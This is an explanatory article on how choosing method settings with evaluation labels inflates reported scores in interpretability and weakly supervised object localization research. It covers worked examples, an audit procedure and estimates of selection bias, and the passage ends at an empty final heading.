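# How tuning on evaluation labels inflates interpretability results, and how to validate without it

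## Explanation scores and the labels they depend on

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its methods produce explanations, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a direction inside a language model that seems to represent a topic. Explanations can be wrong, and different methods can explain the same prediction quite differently, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers therefore score explanations by measuring how well they agree with known answers for a set of examples. A known answer is called the *ground truth*, such as a box that a person drew around an object or a label for the concept a text expresses. The *evaluation labels* are the ground truth for the examples used to compute the final reported score.

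Nearly every method also has *settings*, which are choices the researcher makes that the method does not learn, such as a threshold, a layer, the number of features, or when to stop training. If the researcher uses the evaluation labels to choose them, the score reflects both the method and the researcher's access to the labels, so anyone who later applies the method to unlabelled data should expect worse results.

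### What the methods produce and how researchers score it

An explanation of an image classifier's prediction is usually a heatmap that scores each pixel's influence. Researchers compare the heatmap with a hand-drawn box or outline.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. Its ground truth is a set of labelled examples. A common score is the *AUC*, also written AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The calculation uses no threshold, but the result still depends on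 other settings, such as which layer's activations the researcher chose.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are called *latents*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the standard version, penalises large total activity across the dictionary. Researchers choose the weight of that penalty and the size of the dictionary. SAEs are hard to score because nobody has a list of the features a model contains, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge in *AxBench* (2025). Their benchmark tests latents as concept detectors. They sampled 500 concept descriptions for each task, used language models to generate texts with and without each concept, and measured how well each method told the texts apart. The descriptions came from existing labels for SAE latents,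 so a latent with a poor description can score badly even if it responds cleanly to something else.

The last kind of output is a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge. They can add it at a wide range of strengths, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) covers twenty between 100 and 575. Steered answers have no ground truth, such as a box, to be compared with, so AxBench uses ratings from a second language model instead. The model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A researcher can tune against these ratings just as they can against ground truth.

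### One bird, one heatmap, four scores

*Weakly supervised object localization* (WSOL) means finding an object in an image with a model trained only on image-level class labels. These labels are attractive because writing down a bird's species takes less work than drawing a box around it. The dominant approach is *class activation mapping* (CAM), which turns an image classifier's last feature maps into a heatmap for one class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM.

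Take a classifier that has learned to name bird species. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. These are coarse grids, 14 cells by 14 in the best network of Zhou and colleagues, and each cell records how strongly one learned visual pattern appears in that part of the photograph. To score a species, the network averages every map over its grid and adds up the averages, each multiplied by a weight for that species. CAM uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging:

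M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here f₁(x, y) is the strength of the first pattern at position (x, y), and w₁ is that pattern's weight for the species. The terms for the other patterns in the stack are defined the same way. Stretching M to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap.

A heatmap has no edges, so drawing a box from it requires choosing a threshold. Zhou and colleagues kept the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the tightest box around the largest connected patch. Researchers usually score such a box by *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes, and by convention a box counts as correct at 0.5 or above. On CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, their network located the bird correctly in 41.0%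 of images, compared with 5.5% by chance.

As an invented example, suppose a person has drawn a box 60 pixels wide and 40 high around a bird, an area of 2,400 pixels. The heatmap is brightest at the bird's head and fades towards the tail and the branch behind it. A low threshold gives a box that contains the human-drawn one, and a high threshold gives a box inside it.

| Threshold (share of maximum) | Predicted box | Area | IoU | Correct at 0.5? |
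|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 × 60 | 6,000 | 2,400 / 6,000 = 0.40 | no |
| 0.20 | 80 × 50 | 4,000 | 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.60 | yes |
| 0.35 | 50 × 40 | 2,000 | 2,000 / 2,400 = 0.83 | yes |
| 0.50 | 30 × 30 | 900 | 900 / 2,400 = 0.38 | no |

The heatmap is the same in all four rows, and the classifier is no better at finding birds in the third row than in the first, yet the first row is a failure and the third is a near-perfect hit. Real papers use different thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025), a later method in the same family, sets the threshold at 35% of the maximum. Its localization results also changed with the threshold, although it outperformed three other methods at every threshold compared.

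Suppose a researcher tries these four thresholds on 200 test birds and finds correct boxes for 41%, 60%, 68% and 37% of them. The threshold of 0.35 is then the *oracle setting*, the one that scores best on the evaluation labels. If the paper reports 68%, that figure reflects both CAM and a choice of threshold that required the 200 labeled boxes.

IoU can also penalise a heatmap that explains the classifier accurately. If a classifier recognises a species from its head alone, an accurate heatmap will cover only the head and so outline the bird poorly. A threshold tuned for IoU will favour boxes that reach the tail, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

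### Why ordinary validation data do not help

Machine learning researchers usually guard against this by dividing their data into a *training set*, from which the model learns its parameters, a *validation set*, which they use to choose settings, and a *test set*, which they use only for the final score. This works in ordinary supervised learning because all three sets carry the same kind of label for the same task, as Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues point out in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024). For example, researchers can tune a species classifier on held-out photographs labeled with species names.

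In WSOL, the model learns from species names and is tested on bounding boxes. A validation set consistent with the task has only species names, which are useless for choosing the heatmap threshold. The network predicts the species before anyone thresholds the heatmap, so classification accuracy is identical at 0.10 and 0.50.

Using species labels to decide when to stop training can hurt localization. Murtaza and colleagues tracked localization and classification during training on the bird photographs and found that localization typically peaked early and then declined, while classification took longer to converge. A researcher who stops when classification is best will therefore tend to stop after localization has started to decline.

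Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that even a perfect classifier may not be enough to locate an object. Their example is a duck on a lake. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and few feet, so a patch of water can be stronger evidence for the label "duck" than a patch that shows a foot. If a perfect classifier gives water 0.6 and feet 0.5 (invented figures), any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the lake. Class labels alone do not determine where the object ends, and Choe and colleagues conclude that some localization labels are unavoidable.

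Other methods share this problem to different degrees, depending on what they learn from. It is at least as bad for SAEs, because they are trained without labels and good reconstruction does not show which latent matches a human concept. Probes are affected least, because anyone who trains one already has the right kind of labels and can hold some back. Choosing a probe's layer on the test set is still a mistake, but it is a familiar one that can be fixed by choosing the layer on a separate validation set.

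### Luck and real improvement

The 68% in the bird example can be too high for two reasons. To see them apart, suppose somebody collects several thousand new bird photographs and draws boxes on those too. At the threshold of 0.35, CAM now gets 66%. At 0.20, which a user without any boxes might have copied from Zhou and colleagues, it gets 60%. The published figure exceeds what that user obtains by eight points:

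68 − 60 = (68 − 66) + (66 − 60)

The first bracket is *selection bias*, the upward error, averaged over many such studies, that comes from reporting the best of several noisy scores. In any single study, ordinary sampling error is mixed in with it. Because two hundred birds are only a sample, the threshold that scored highest on them was probably a bit lucky as well as good, and that luck won't carry over to new photographs.

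Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tracked how this kind of luck affects results as tuning proceeds. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier's settings on each one to reduce its estimated error. On average, the estimated error fell throughout. The true error, which they could compute because they had made the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning started to fit what they call the "meaningless statistical peculiarities of the sample". One can calculate the size of the bias, which depends on how many settings are compared and how noisy their scores are.

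The second bracket, six points, is a *label-dependent gain*, a real improvement that comes from choosing settings with ground truth. The threshold of 0.35 is better for these birds, so a researcher who repeats the experiment on new photographs will find the same gain. A user without ground truth cannot obtain it, because they cannot tell from their own data that 0.35 is the better threshold.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined claims that language models learn a task from a handful of examples. Earlier researchers had often chosen the wording of the prompt using many additional labelled examples. Perez and colleagues gave nine models five examples for each of 41 kinds of factual question and selected among up to 16 prompts using only those five. The chosen prompts did 5 to 7 percentage points worse on average than the best prompt by held-out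 accuracy, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the settings of ADAPET, a few-shot training method, the loss was 2 to 10% across eight tasks. Some of the prompt gap may be selection bias, if the accuracy used to identify the best prompt was also the accuracy reported for it, but selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The remedy depends on the cause, and for selection bias it is enough to choose settings on one set of examples and score them on another. Wu and colleagues do this for steering in AxBench by splitting the instructions in half, picking the best steering strength on one half and reporting the score on the other. When data are too scarce for a fixed split, Cawley and Talbot recommend treating the choice of settings as part of training and repeating it for every new sample.

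Scoring on held-out examples does not remove the gain that comes from tuning on labels. A researcher can tune the threshold on one set of bird images with bounding boxes and report an unbiased score on another, but a user without boxes cannot tune the method that way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, address the same problem in image classifiers that must work on kinds of images absent from their training data. They argue that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings, and that researchers who tune on the test domain should say so and should not compare their results with baselines tuned without that access. Their own "oracle" comparison selects settings on a held-out part of the test domain, so it avoids reusing the scored examples but still benefits from test-domain labels.

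The remaining options are to choose settings without ground truth, or to disclose the labels and count them among the method's requirements. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) took the second option in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. They gave every localization method the same small set of images with bounding boxes, and found that five methods published after CAM showed no major improvement over it. Murtaza and colleagues object that a real user of weakly supervised object localization has no boxed images, and that anyone who did could train on them directly. Choe and colleagues had already made the second point. The disagreement is about who the user is. Someone able to draw a thousand boxes can get much of the gain that depends on labels, so a score that includes that gain is a fair forecast for them.

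## Tracing which settings were chosen with evaluation labels

Whether a published score contains selection bias or a label-dependent gain depends on how the researchers chose each setting, and they rarely explain all of those choices in one place. An auditor has to piece the history together from the methods section, the appendix, the results tables and the released code. It helps to work in a fixed order:

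1. List every setting, including those that look like routine, such as how the heatmap is normalised, when training stops and how a box is drawn from the map.
2. For each setting, write down the candidates the researchers tried. If they mention only the winner, write "unknown", not "one".
3. Write down which data they consulted and which labels those data carried.
4. Write down who or what made the choice, which may be a script, a person looking at pictures or an earlier paper.
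5. Mark every setting whose choice involved the evaluation labels.
6. Check each entry against the released code.

The third step can go wrong because a validation set is sometimes also the evaluation set. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its test set is not available, so many researchers report their final results on its validation set, as Choe and colleagues note. When they report on that set, a threshold "tuned on the ImageNet validation set" was tuned on evaluation labels. The CUB bird photographs come in only two parts, 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, so it is worth asking where the boxes came from when researchers describe tuning on CUB and mention no third set of images.

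The fifth step has one too. Anyone who looks at a test photograph can see where the bird is, so they have consulted its ground truth even if they never open the annotation file.

### How the labels get in, and what they leave behind

Most of the documented cases come from five WSOL methods that followed CAM. CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and each of the five is designed to spread the heatmap over the rest. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) blanks out random patches of the training images. ACoL erases the first classifier's strongest regions from the features and trains a second classifier on what remains. SPG trains the network on rough object masks made from its own most confident regions. ADL randomly hides the strongest region of a feature map during training, and CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another.

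A grid search tries every value in a list and keeps the one that scores best, so running it on the test set tunes the setting on evaluation labels. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Self-produced Guidance for Weakly-supervised Object Localization*, write that they adjusted SPG's box thresholds "to the optimal values using grid search method". Finding the optimal values requires a set of true boxes, and they do not name the set they used. The audit entry is therefore "unknown" until someone finds the search code and checks which images it ran on. In a paper's text, the usual signs of a grid search are the word "optimal" beside a threshold or an oddly precise value such as 0.17.

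**Ablation tables computed on the test set.** An ablation table compares versions of a method that differ in one component or setting. If the same number appears in the table's best row and as the headline result, that is a sign that the setting was chosen with test labels.

Choe and Shim (2019), in *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, applied their dropout layer (ADL) to between one and five of a network's feature maps and measured how often the network got both the species and the bounding box right on CUB's test photographs. The scores were 41.73% with one feature map, then 48.02%, 52.36%, 48.46% and 49.6% as they added the others. They used the 52.36% from three feature maps in their comparison with other methods, where it was 6.4 points above ACoL's 45.92%. With ADL on all five feature maps, the lead would have been 3.7 points.

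ACoL shows the same sign of tuning. In *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018) tried five values for the threshold that decides which regions to erase. On ImageNet the error was 62.62% at 0.5 and 54.17% at 0.6, and they used the 0.6 result as their headline figure. CAM's error on the same kind of network was 57.20%, so at 0.5 ACoL did worse than the method it was meant to improve. For the birds, their headline figure is the result at 0.7. A setting that changes from one dataset or network to the next is a hint that somebody looked at scores on each.

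A table of test scores for different settings doesn't prove that a paper used those scores to choose its setting, though. Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, compared patch sizes on the ImageNet validation images and then used "our best model" in the main comparison on the same images. This selection was mild, since with the GoogLeNet network HaS scored 45.21% at the best size and 44.62% at the worst, against 43.60% for CAM. They also varied how often a patch is hidden, but kept the rate at a half even though hiding a third of the patches scored higher with the AlexNet network (38.05%, against 37.65% in their main result). So an auditor should compare the main result with the scores in the table before marking a setting as chosen with evaluation labels.

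Choe and colleagues list ablation tables from all three papers as examples of tuning on the test set. Choe and one coauthor, Shim, had published ADL themselves, which suggests the practice was ordinary at the time and nobody was hiding it.

Training yields a slightly different network, or checkpoint, after every epoch (one pass through the training data). If a script scores each checkpoint on the test images and saves the best, it has used the evaluation labels to choose the stopping point. In a paper, the sign is a phrase like "averaged best performances during training", which *CutMix* (2019) uses for experiments on image classification, not localization. In code, the sign is a "best score so far" that the script updates from test results, or a data loader named "val" that reads the test folder. Choe and colleagues saw localization scores fluctuate a lot in the early epochs, which makes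 the maximum unstable, and they recommend comparing the last checkpoints instead.

Often, only the code shows that settings were chosen with evaluation labels. Murtaza and colleagues point to the official code of HaS, ACoL and ADL as evidence that early researchers chose settings by test performance. They also found the test set used for validation in the public code of SAT, a method from 2023, three years after Choe and colleagues had published a protocol forbidding it. In their own runs on the birds, when they chose the configuration and threshold using hand-drawn boxes on separate photographs instead of the test boxes, CAM's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 69.2% and ADL's from 76.6% to 72.7%. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two sets of photographs, since the separate ones were collected later from Flickr.

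Singh and Lee set the box threshold at 20% of the heatmap's maximum for AlexNet and 30% for GoogLeNet after "observing a few qualitative results on training data". Choe and colleagues cite this as a case of hidden supervision, but their quotation omits "on training data". Because the method was later scored on different images, this choice adds no selection bias. A person did use their knowledge of where the objects were, but a user with unlabelled photographs can also look at a few heatmaps, so most of this gain is available to the user too.

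In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew boxes around ships and aircraft in radar images. They chose a threshold of 45% of the maximum because it "yielded satisfactory localization results". At 30% the box took in too much background, and at higher values it covered only part of the target. They do not say whether they used training or test images to make this choice. They also report no box accuracy, so the choice did not inflate a reported score. Box accuracy could be inflated if someone reused the 45% threshold and scored it on the same images.

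**A default inherited from an earlier paper** is marked by the word "following" and a citation. The copied value still depends on whatever data was used to choose it, so the auditor has to follow the citations back until they find an explanation for the choice or run out of citations. For CAM's 20%, the search ends immediately because Zhou and colleagues give the number without a reason.

Researchers copy scores as well as settings. In its main WSOL comparison, *CutMix* reports 52.53% for CutMix and 52.36% for ADL on the birds with the same network. The ADL figure is the best row of Choe and Shim's ablation. The 0.17-point difference means little, because neighbouring rows in that ablation lie between 48% and 50%, and plain CAM on the same network scored 34.41% in one paper and 37.12% in the other.

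Researchers can tune on evaluation labels during development by running the test, changing something, and running it again. No single step looks like a search, but Choe and colleagues count repeated checks of different configurations as a violation of their protocol, because each check uses more of the labels. This kind of tuning leaves the least evidence. Commit histories and old log files sometimes give a rough count of the runs, and otherwise the auditor has to ask the researchers.

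An audit can also show that a setting did not inflate a result. Zhou and colleagues found on ImageNet's validation images that CAM did better when they drew several boxes per photograph, some tight and some loose. They then tested this rule on ImageNet's separate test set, where it cut the error from 42.9% to 37.1% with five guesses per image. Choosing the rule on validation images added no selection bias to the test figure, although they needed labeled boxes to find the rule.

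### One threshold in six papers

Choe and colleagues applied the last step of the audit, checking the code, to the box threshold of all six methods:

| Method | In the paper | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.2, max | 0.2, max |
| HaS | Follows CAM, varies by network | Follows CAM |
| ACoL | Follows CAM | Unknown value, min-max |
| SPG | Grid search | Unknown value, min-max |
| ADL | Not discussed | 0.2, min-max, varies by network |
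| CutMix | 0.15, max | 0.15, min-max |

"Max" and "min-max" are two ways of normalising a heatmap before applying the threshold. Max normalisation divides every value by the largest one. Min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value first, so the map always runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a photograph's heatmap values run from 2 to 10. With max normalisation, a threshold of 0.15 keeps everything above 1.5, which is the whole photograph. With min-max normalisation, it keeps everything above 2 + 0.15 × 8 = 3.2, so the dimmest areas drop out. The CutMix entry is therefore a mismatch, even though the number is the same in both columns.

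Only CAM's two entries match exactly. The catalogue shows that readers could not have reproduced the boxes from the text of these papers alone, and that part of any difference between two methods may come from the threshold. It does not prove that anyone tuned the other thresholds on test boxes.

### An audit filled in

Suppose a team publishes a new patch-hiding method and reports correct boxes for 71% of 200 test birds. Each row in this invented example has a counterpart above.

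| Setting | Candidates tried | Data and labels consulted | Who or what chose | Evaluation labels used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3 | Validation photographs, species names | Script, by species accuracy | No |
| Size of hidden patches | 3 | Test photographs, boxes | Authors, from an ablation table | Yes |
| Training epoch | 50 | Test photographs, boxes | Script that saves the best epoch (in the code only) | Yes |
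| Heatmap normalisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; paper and code differ | Unknown |
| Box threshold | 4 | 12 test photographs, no annotation file | One author, by eye | Yes |
| Box around the largest patch | 1 | None | Copied from CAM | Unknown |
| IoU cut-off of 0.5 | 1 | None | Convention | No |
| Overall design | About 30 versions | Test photographs, boxes | Authors, after each test run | Yes |

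Four of the eight rows are marked "yes", and an auditor who had read only the paper would have missed at least one of them. The table does not give the size of the error in the 71%, but it shows which choices someone would have to repeat on other photographs to measure it. The second column gives the number of candidates, which affects the size of the selection bias. For a language model, the rows would instead include the layer, the number of latents and the steering strength, but the columns would stay the same. "We report the best layer" would be recorded as a grid search.

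### Deciding before looking

Most of those entries exist because the team made a choice after seeing a result. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) propose guidelines for a field where such choices are easy to make. They used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods to genomic data. Of these papers, 86% used a single method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and most reported only one to three successes. They then tested five methods on models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. For two of the five proteins, the regions that the methods marked as important almost never coincided with the known binding sites, but convincing examples were easy to pick out.

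Under their minimum standards, researchers should define precise quantitative criteria before examining any explanations, compute the scores on all test samples, and state how they selected any examples they show. For laboratory experiments, they should also register the validation targets in advance. The guidelines cover criteria and reporting, but the same practice works for settings. If the invented team had written down "patches of 32 pixels, last epoch, threshold 0.2 after max normalisation, one test run" before producing a heatmap, the four "yes" entries would have been "no". The team could still publish an ablation table, but could not present its best row as the main result. Comparing the code with the written plan would also make the mismatch in normalisation easy to spot.

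A value fixed in advance may suit the network badly. The team can avoid this by registering a rule for choosing the value, for example "the best of these four thresholds on 100 photographs outside the test set". If those photographs have boxes, the team has to disclose them. Registering an inherited default doesn't make it less doubtful, because that doesn't explain where it came from.

A criterion can depend on evaluation labels even when researchers set it in advance. Zhou, Huang and Li scored each method by taking the stretch of DNA with the highest total importance and measuring its overlap with the annotated binding site. They made the stretch exactly as long as that site. They did this for all five methods, so the comparison between them is fair. A biologist studying a well-known protein will often know the length anyway, but one searching for an unknown binding pattern will not, and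 should expect lower overlaps than the published ones.

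## Calculating how much picking the best result inflates a score

An auditor who knows how many settings a team tried, and on how many test examples, can estimate how much of the winning score is due to luck. The estimate covers only selection bias, because the auditor cannot infer the size of a label-dependent gain from the number of settings tried.

### The best of thirty equal settings

Start with one setting that gives a correct box on half of all photographs. On a test set of n photographs its score will miss the true 50% by some chance amount, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

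s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true accuracy. With p = 0.5 and n = 200, s is 3.5 percentage points. A single score is as likely to be above p as below it, so it is unbiased.

Now suppose that a researcher tries K settings, that each is truly correct on half of all photographs, and that their errors are independent. Each observed score is then roughly 50% plus s times a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The top score belongs to the setting with the largest draw, so on average it exceeds the truth by

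bias = s × m(K)

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K such draws. There is no simple formula for m(K), but tables exist. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists the expected distance between the largest and smallest draw, which by symmetry is twice m(K). For ten draws the distance is 3.078, so m(10) is 1.54. For thirty draws m is 2.04, and the bias on 200 photographs is 3.5 × 2.04, or about 7.2 points. Thirty settings that are all right half the time will produce, on average, a headline score of 57%.

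There is also a simple upper limit. As Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes, m(K) is at most √(2 ln K), even if the draws are not independent. The proof is short. Take any positive number λ. Because the exponential function curves upwards, exp(λ × the average maximum) is at most the average of exp(λ × the maximum). The largest draw is one of the K draws, so its exponential cannot exceed the sum of all K exponentials, each of which averages exp(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

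m(K) ≤ (ln K)/λ + λ/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K).

| Settings tried (K) | m(K) | √(2 ln K) | Bias, 200 images | Bias, 10,000 images | Bias, 200 images, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
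| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The biases are in percentage points, for accuracy near 50%. Trying 100 settings instead of 10 adds 3.4 points to the bias on 200 images. Using 10,000 images instead of 200 divides every bias by seven, so the size of the test set matters much more than the exact number of settings.

This inflation is small for some of the audited papers. Choe and Shim reported the best of five versions of ADL on 5,794 bird photographs, where s is about 0.66 points. Even if all five versions had been equally good, picking the best would have added only about 0.8 points by chance, compared with ADL's 6.4-point lead over ACoL. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, picking the best of thirty equally good settings would add less than half a point. Where tuning on labels raised scores on these benchmarks by several points, most of the increase was probably label-dependent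 gain.

### Settings scored on the same examples

The last column of the table adjusts for the fact that researchers normally score every setting on the same images. If the sample happens to contain many easy birds, all the scores go up together, which does not help one setting beat another.

To put this in the formula, split the error of each score into a part common to all settings and a part of its own. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the common part has variance r × s² and the individual part has variance (1 − r) × s². The common part averages zero whichever setting wins, so only the individual part contributes to the bias:

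bias = s × √(1 − r) × m(K)

With r = 0.9, the 7.2 points shrink to 2.3.

A researcher can get the same result by counting disagreements. Let q be the share of images on which exactly one of two equally accurate settings is right. Then s√(1 − r) equals √(q / (2n)). At 50% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means two settings disagree on 5% of the images, or ten out of 200. Neighbouring thresholds often disagree on fewer than that. Neighbouring layers of a language model also tend to make the same mistakes, which helps limit the bias introduced by choosing a layer.

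We can also express the correlation as an *effective number of settings*, the number of independent settings that would produce the same bias. Thirty settings with correlation 0.9 give a bias of 0.65 standard errors. Two independent settings would give 0.56 and three would give 0.85, so the effective number is between two and three.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much testing every configuration on the same examples reduces the inflation. They ran one language model on 4,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark in eight configurations, which differed in sampling temperature, number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step. They then repeatedly drew a small sample of questions, picked the configuration that scored best on it, and compared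 its score with the best accuracy any configuration had on all 4,000. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was 3.09 points too high on average. When each configuration got its own eight questions, it was 18.87 points too high. The inflation was larger in the second design because the standard error is 2.8 times as large with eight questions as with 64, and because errors no longer cancel when configurations are compared on different questions.

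An auditor who ignores the correlation will overestimate the bias. Zhang and Zhao (2026, *Winning by Peeking*) did so at first with Orcetra, their own program that automatically chooses and tunes a prediction model. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best. Using s and √(2 ln K) without correcting for shared examples, they expected an inflation of up to 1.30 points. When they logged the scores, the best test score was only 0.27 points higher than the test score of the candidate chosen on validation data. Part of the gap between 1.30 and 0.27 arises because they measured from a well-chosen candidate, whereas the formula measures from the candidates' common average. They still recommend the uncorrected figure as a screen, and advise readers not to trust one method's lead over another if it is smaller than this figure.

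### A tuned method against a baseline run once

Suppose a new method and a baseline both locate half of all birds. The team tries the new method at thirty settings on 200 test photographs and reports the best score, but runs the baseline only once, at its default setting. If the errors are independent, the baseline scores 50% on average and the new method 57.2%, so the new method appears to beat an equally good one by 7.2 points. If all the scores, including the baseline's, have correlation 0.9 with each other, the false lead is 2.3 points. With independent errors and 10,000 photographs, it is 1.0 point.

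Even a small bias can change which program wins when the margins are thin. Zhang and Zhao compared Orcetra with two rival programs that chose their models without looking at the test data. At first Orcetra won on 57.1% of 513 datasets. In a corrected experiment, they scored the same searches in two ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of them when it selected on test scores and on 32.7% when it selected on validation scores. Selecting on test scores thus accounted for 4.8 points of the fall from 57.1%, and most of the rest came from holding all three programs to the same computing time. Selecting on test scores made no difference to the score on two thirds of the classification datasets, but it added 3.25 points on one.

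Cawley and Talbot deliberately biased a comparison of three classifiers so that one appeared to win. When they retuned each classifier for every sample of the data, the three were practically tied across thirteen datasets, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then tuned the first classifier on only the first five samples and used the median of the chosen settings for all the samples, a shortcut that was common at the time. Its average rank improved to 1.23, the other two worsened to 2.38 each, and the difference was significant on a standard test. Some of the examples used for tuning reappeared in later test sets. Taking the median also made the settings more reliable, which gave the classifier an advantage even when they removed this overlap.

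Giving the baseline thirty tries as well removes the 7.2-point lead in the invented example, although both scores remain too high. But in general, the two biases cancel only if the settings of both methods vary to the same degree. When Cawley and Talbot applied the same shortcut to two classifiers, it favoured one of them significantly on five of the thirteen datasets. On the heart disease data, it lowered one classifier's error by 1.01 points and the other's by 0.27.

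Researchers often want to know whether a tuned prompt beats a language model's default one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting the best of a shortlist of tuned prompts gave scores above the paper's reference value, by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points in each of four sets of experiments. In 67 of 176 comparisons, it also led to a different conclusion from the reference about whether tuning had helped. These figures probably overstate the selection bias. The reference was close to a plain average over the shortlist, so some of the excess may be there because the best prompt really was better than the others.

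### What selection can find in pure noise

Researchers can rule out real improvement by using data with no signal. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 simulated patients with 6,000 random gene measurements each. The patients were split evenly between two labels unrelated to the genes, so every classifier's true error was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and averages the errors on the held-out parts. The lowest error found by tuning averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. For the first, it was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. Repeating the tuning inside every split removed nearly all the bias.

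Forty coin flips have a standard error of 7.9 points, so picking the best of about ten independent settings would produce the 12.2-point bias, and picking the best of about four would produce the 8.3-point bias. The effective numbers of settings are probably lower, because the cross-validated errors varied more than coin flips do. Varma and Simon also give an argument that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If K settings are equally good and each score independently has an even chance of being too high, the probability that at least one is too high is 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 94% for four settings.

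On real data the effect is usually smaller. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier with just two settings on all the data before dividing it for cross-validation. This made the error look 0.02 to 1.19 points lower across the thirteen datasets than retuning in every division did. In many cases the difference was about as large as the typical gap between competing algorithms.

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they chose which parts of the brain to analyse. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers often keep only those that respond to the experiment. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected responsive voxels using all the scanning runs, including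 those later used for testing. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judging task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

Selecting the voxels without using the test runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, the task could no longer be identified, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The task finding was therefore an artefact, and the object finding was real but exaggerated. The original scores alone were not enough to tell them apart.

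An inflation of 40 points is much more than picking a single best setting would produce. The classifier combined many selected voxels, each of which fit the test runs slightly by chance, and these small effects added up. A researcher who selects a group of SAE latents on the evaluation examples and combines them into one detector runs the same risk.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also showed that the effect persists even with strict statistics. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and selected voxels by how much more strongly they responded to A than to a third condition. A test at the 5% level then showed a false difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations. They found that 57 of the 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one circular analysis of this kind, and 20 more might have. They did not conclude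 that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been slight or affected only a side result.

### Where the formula gives the wrong answer

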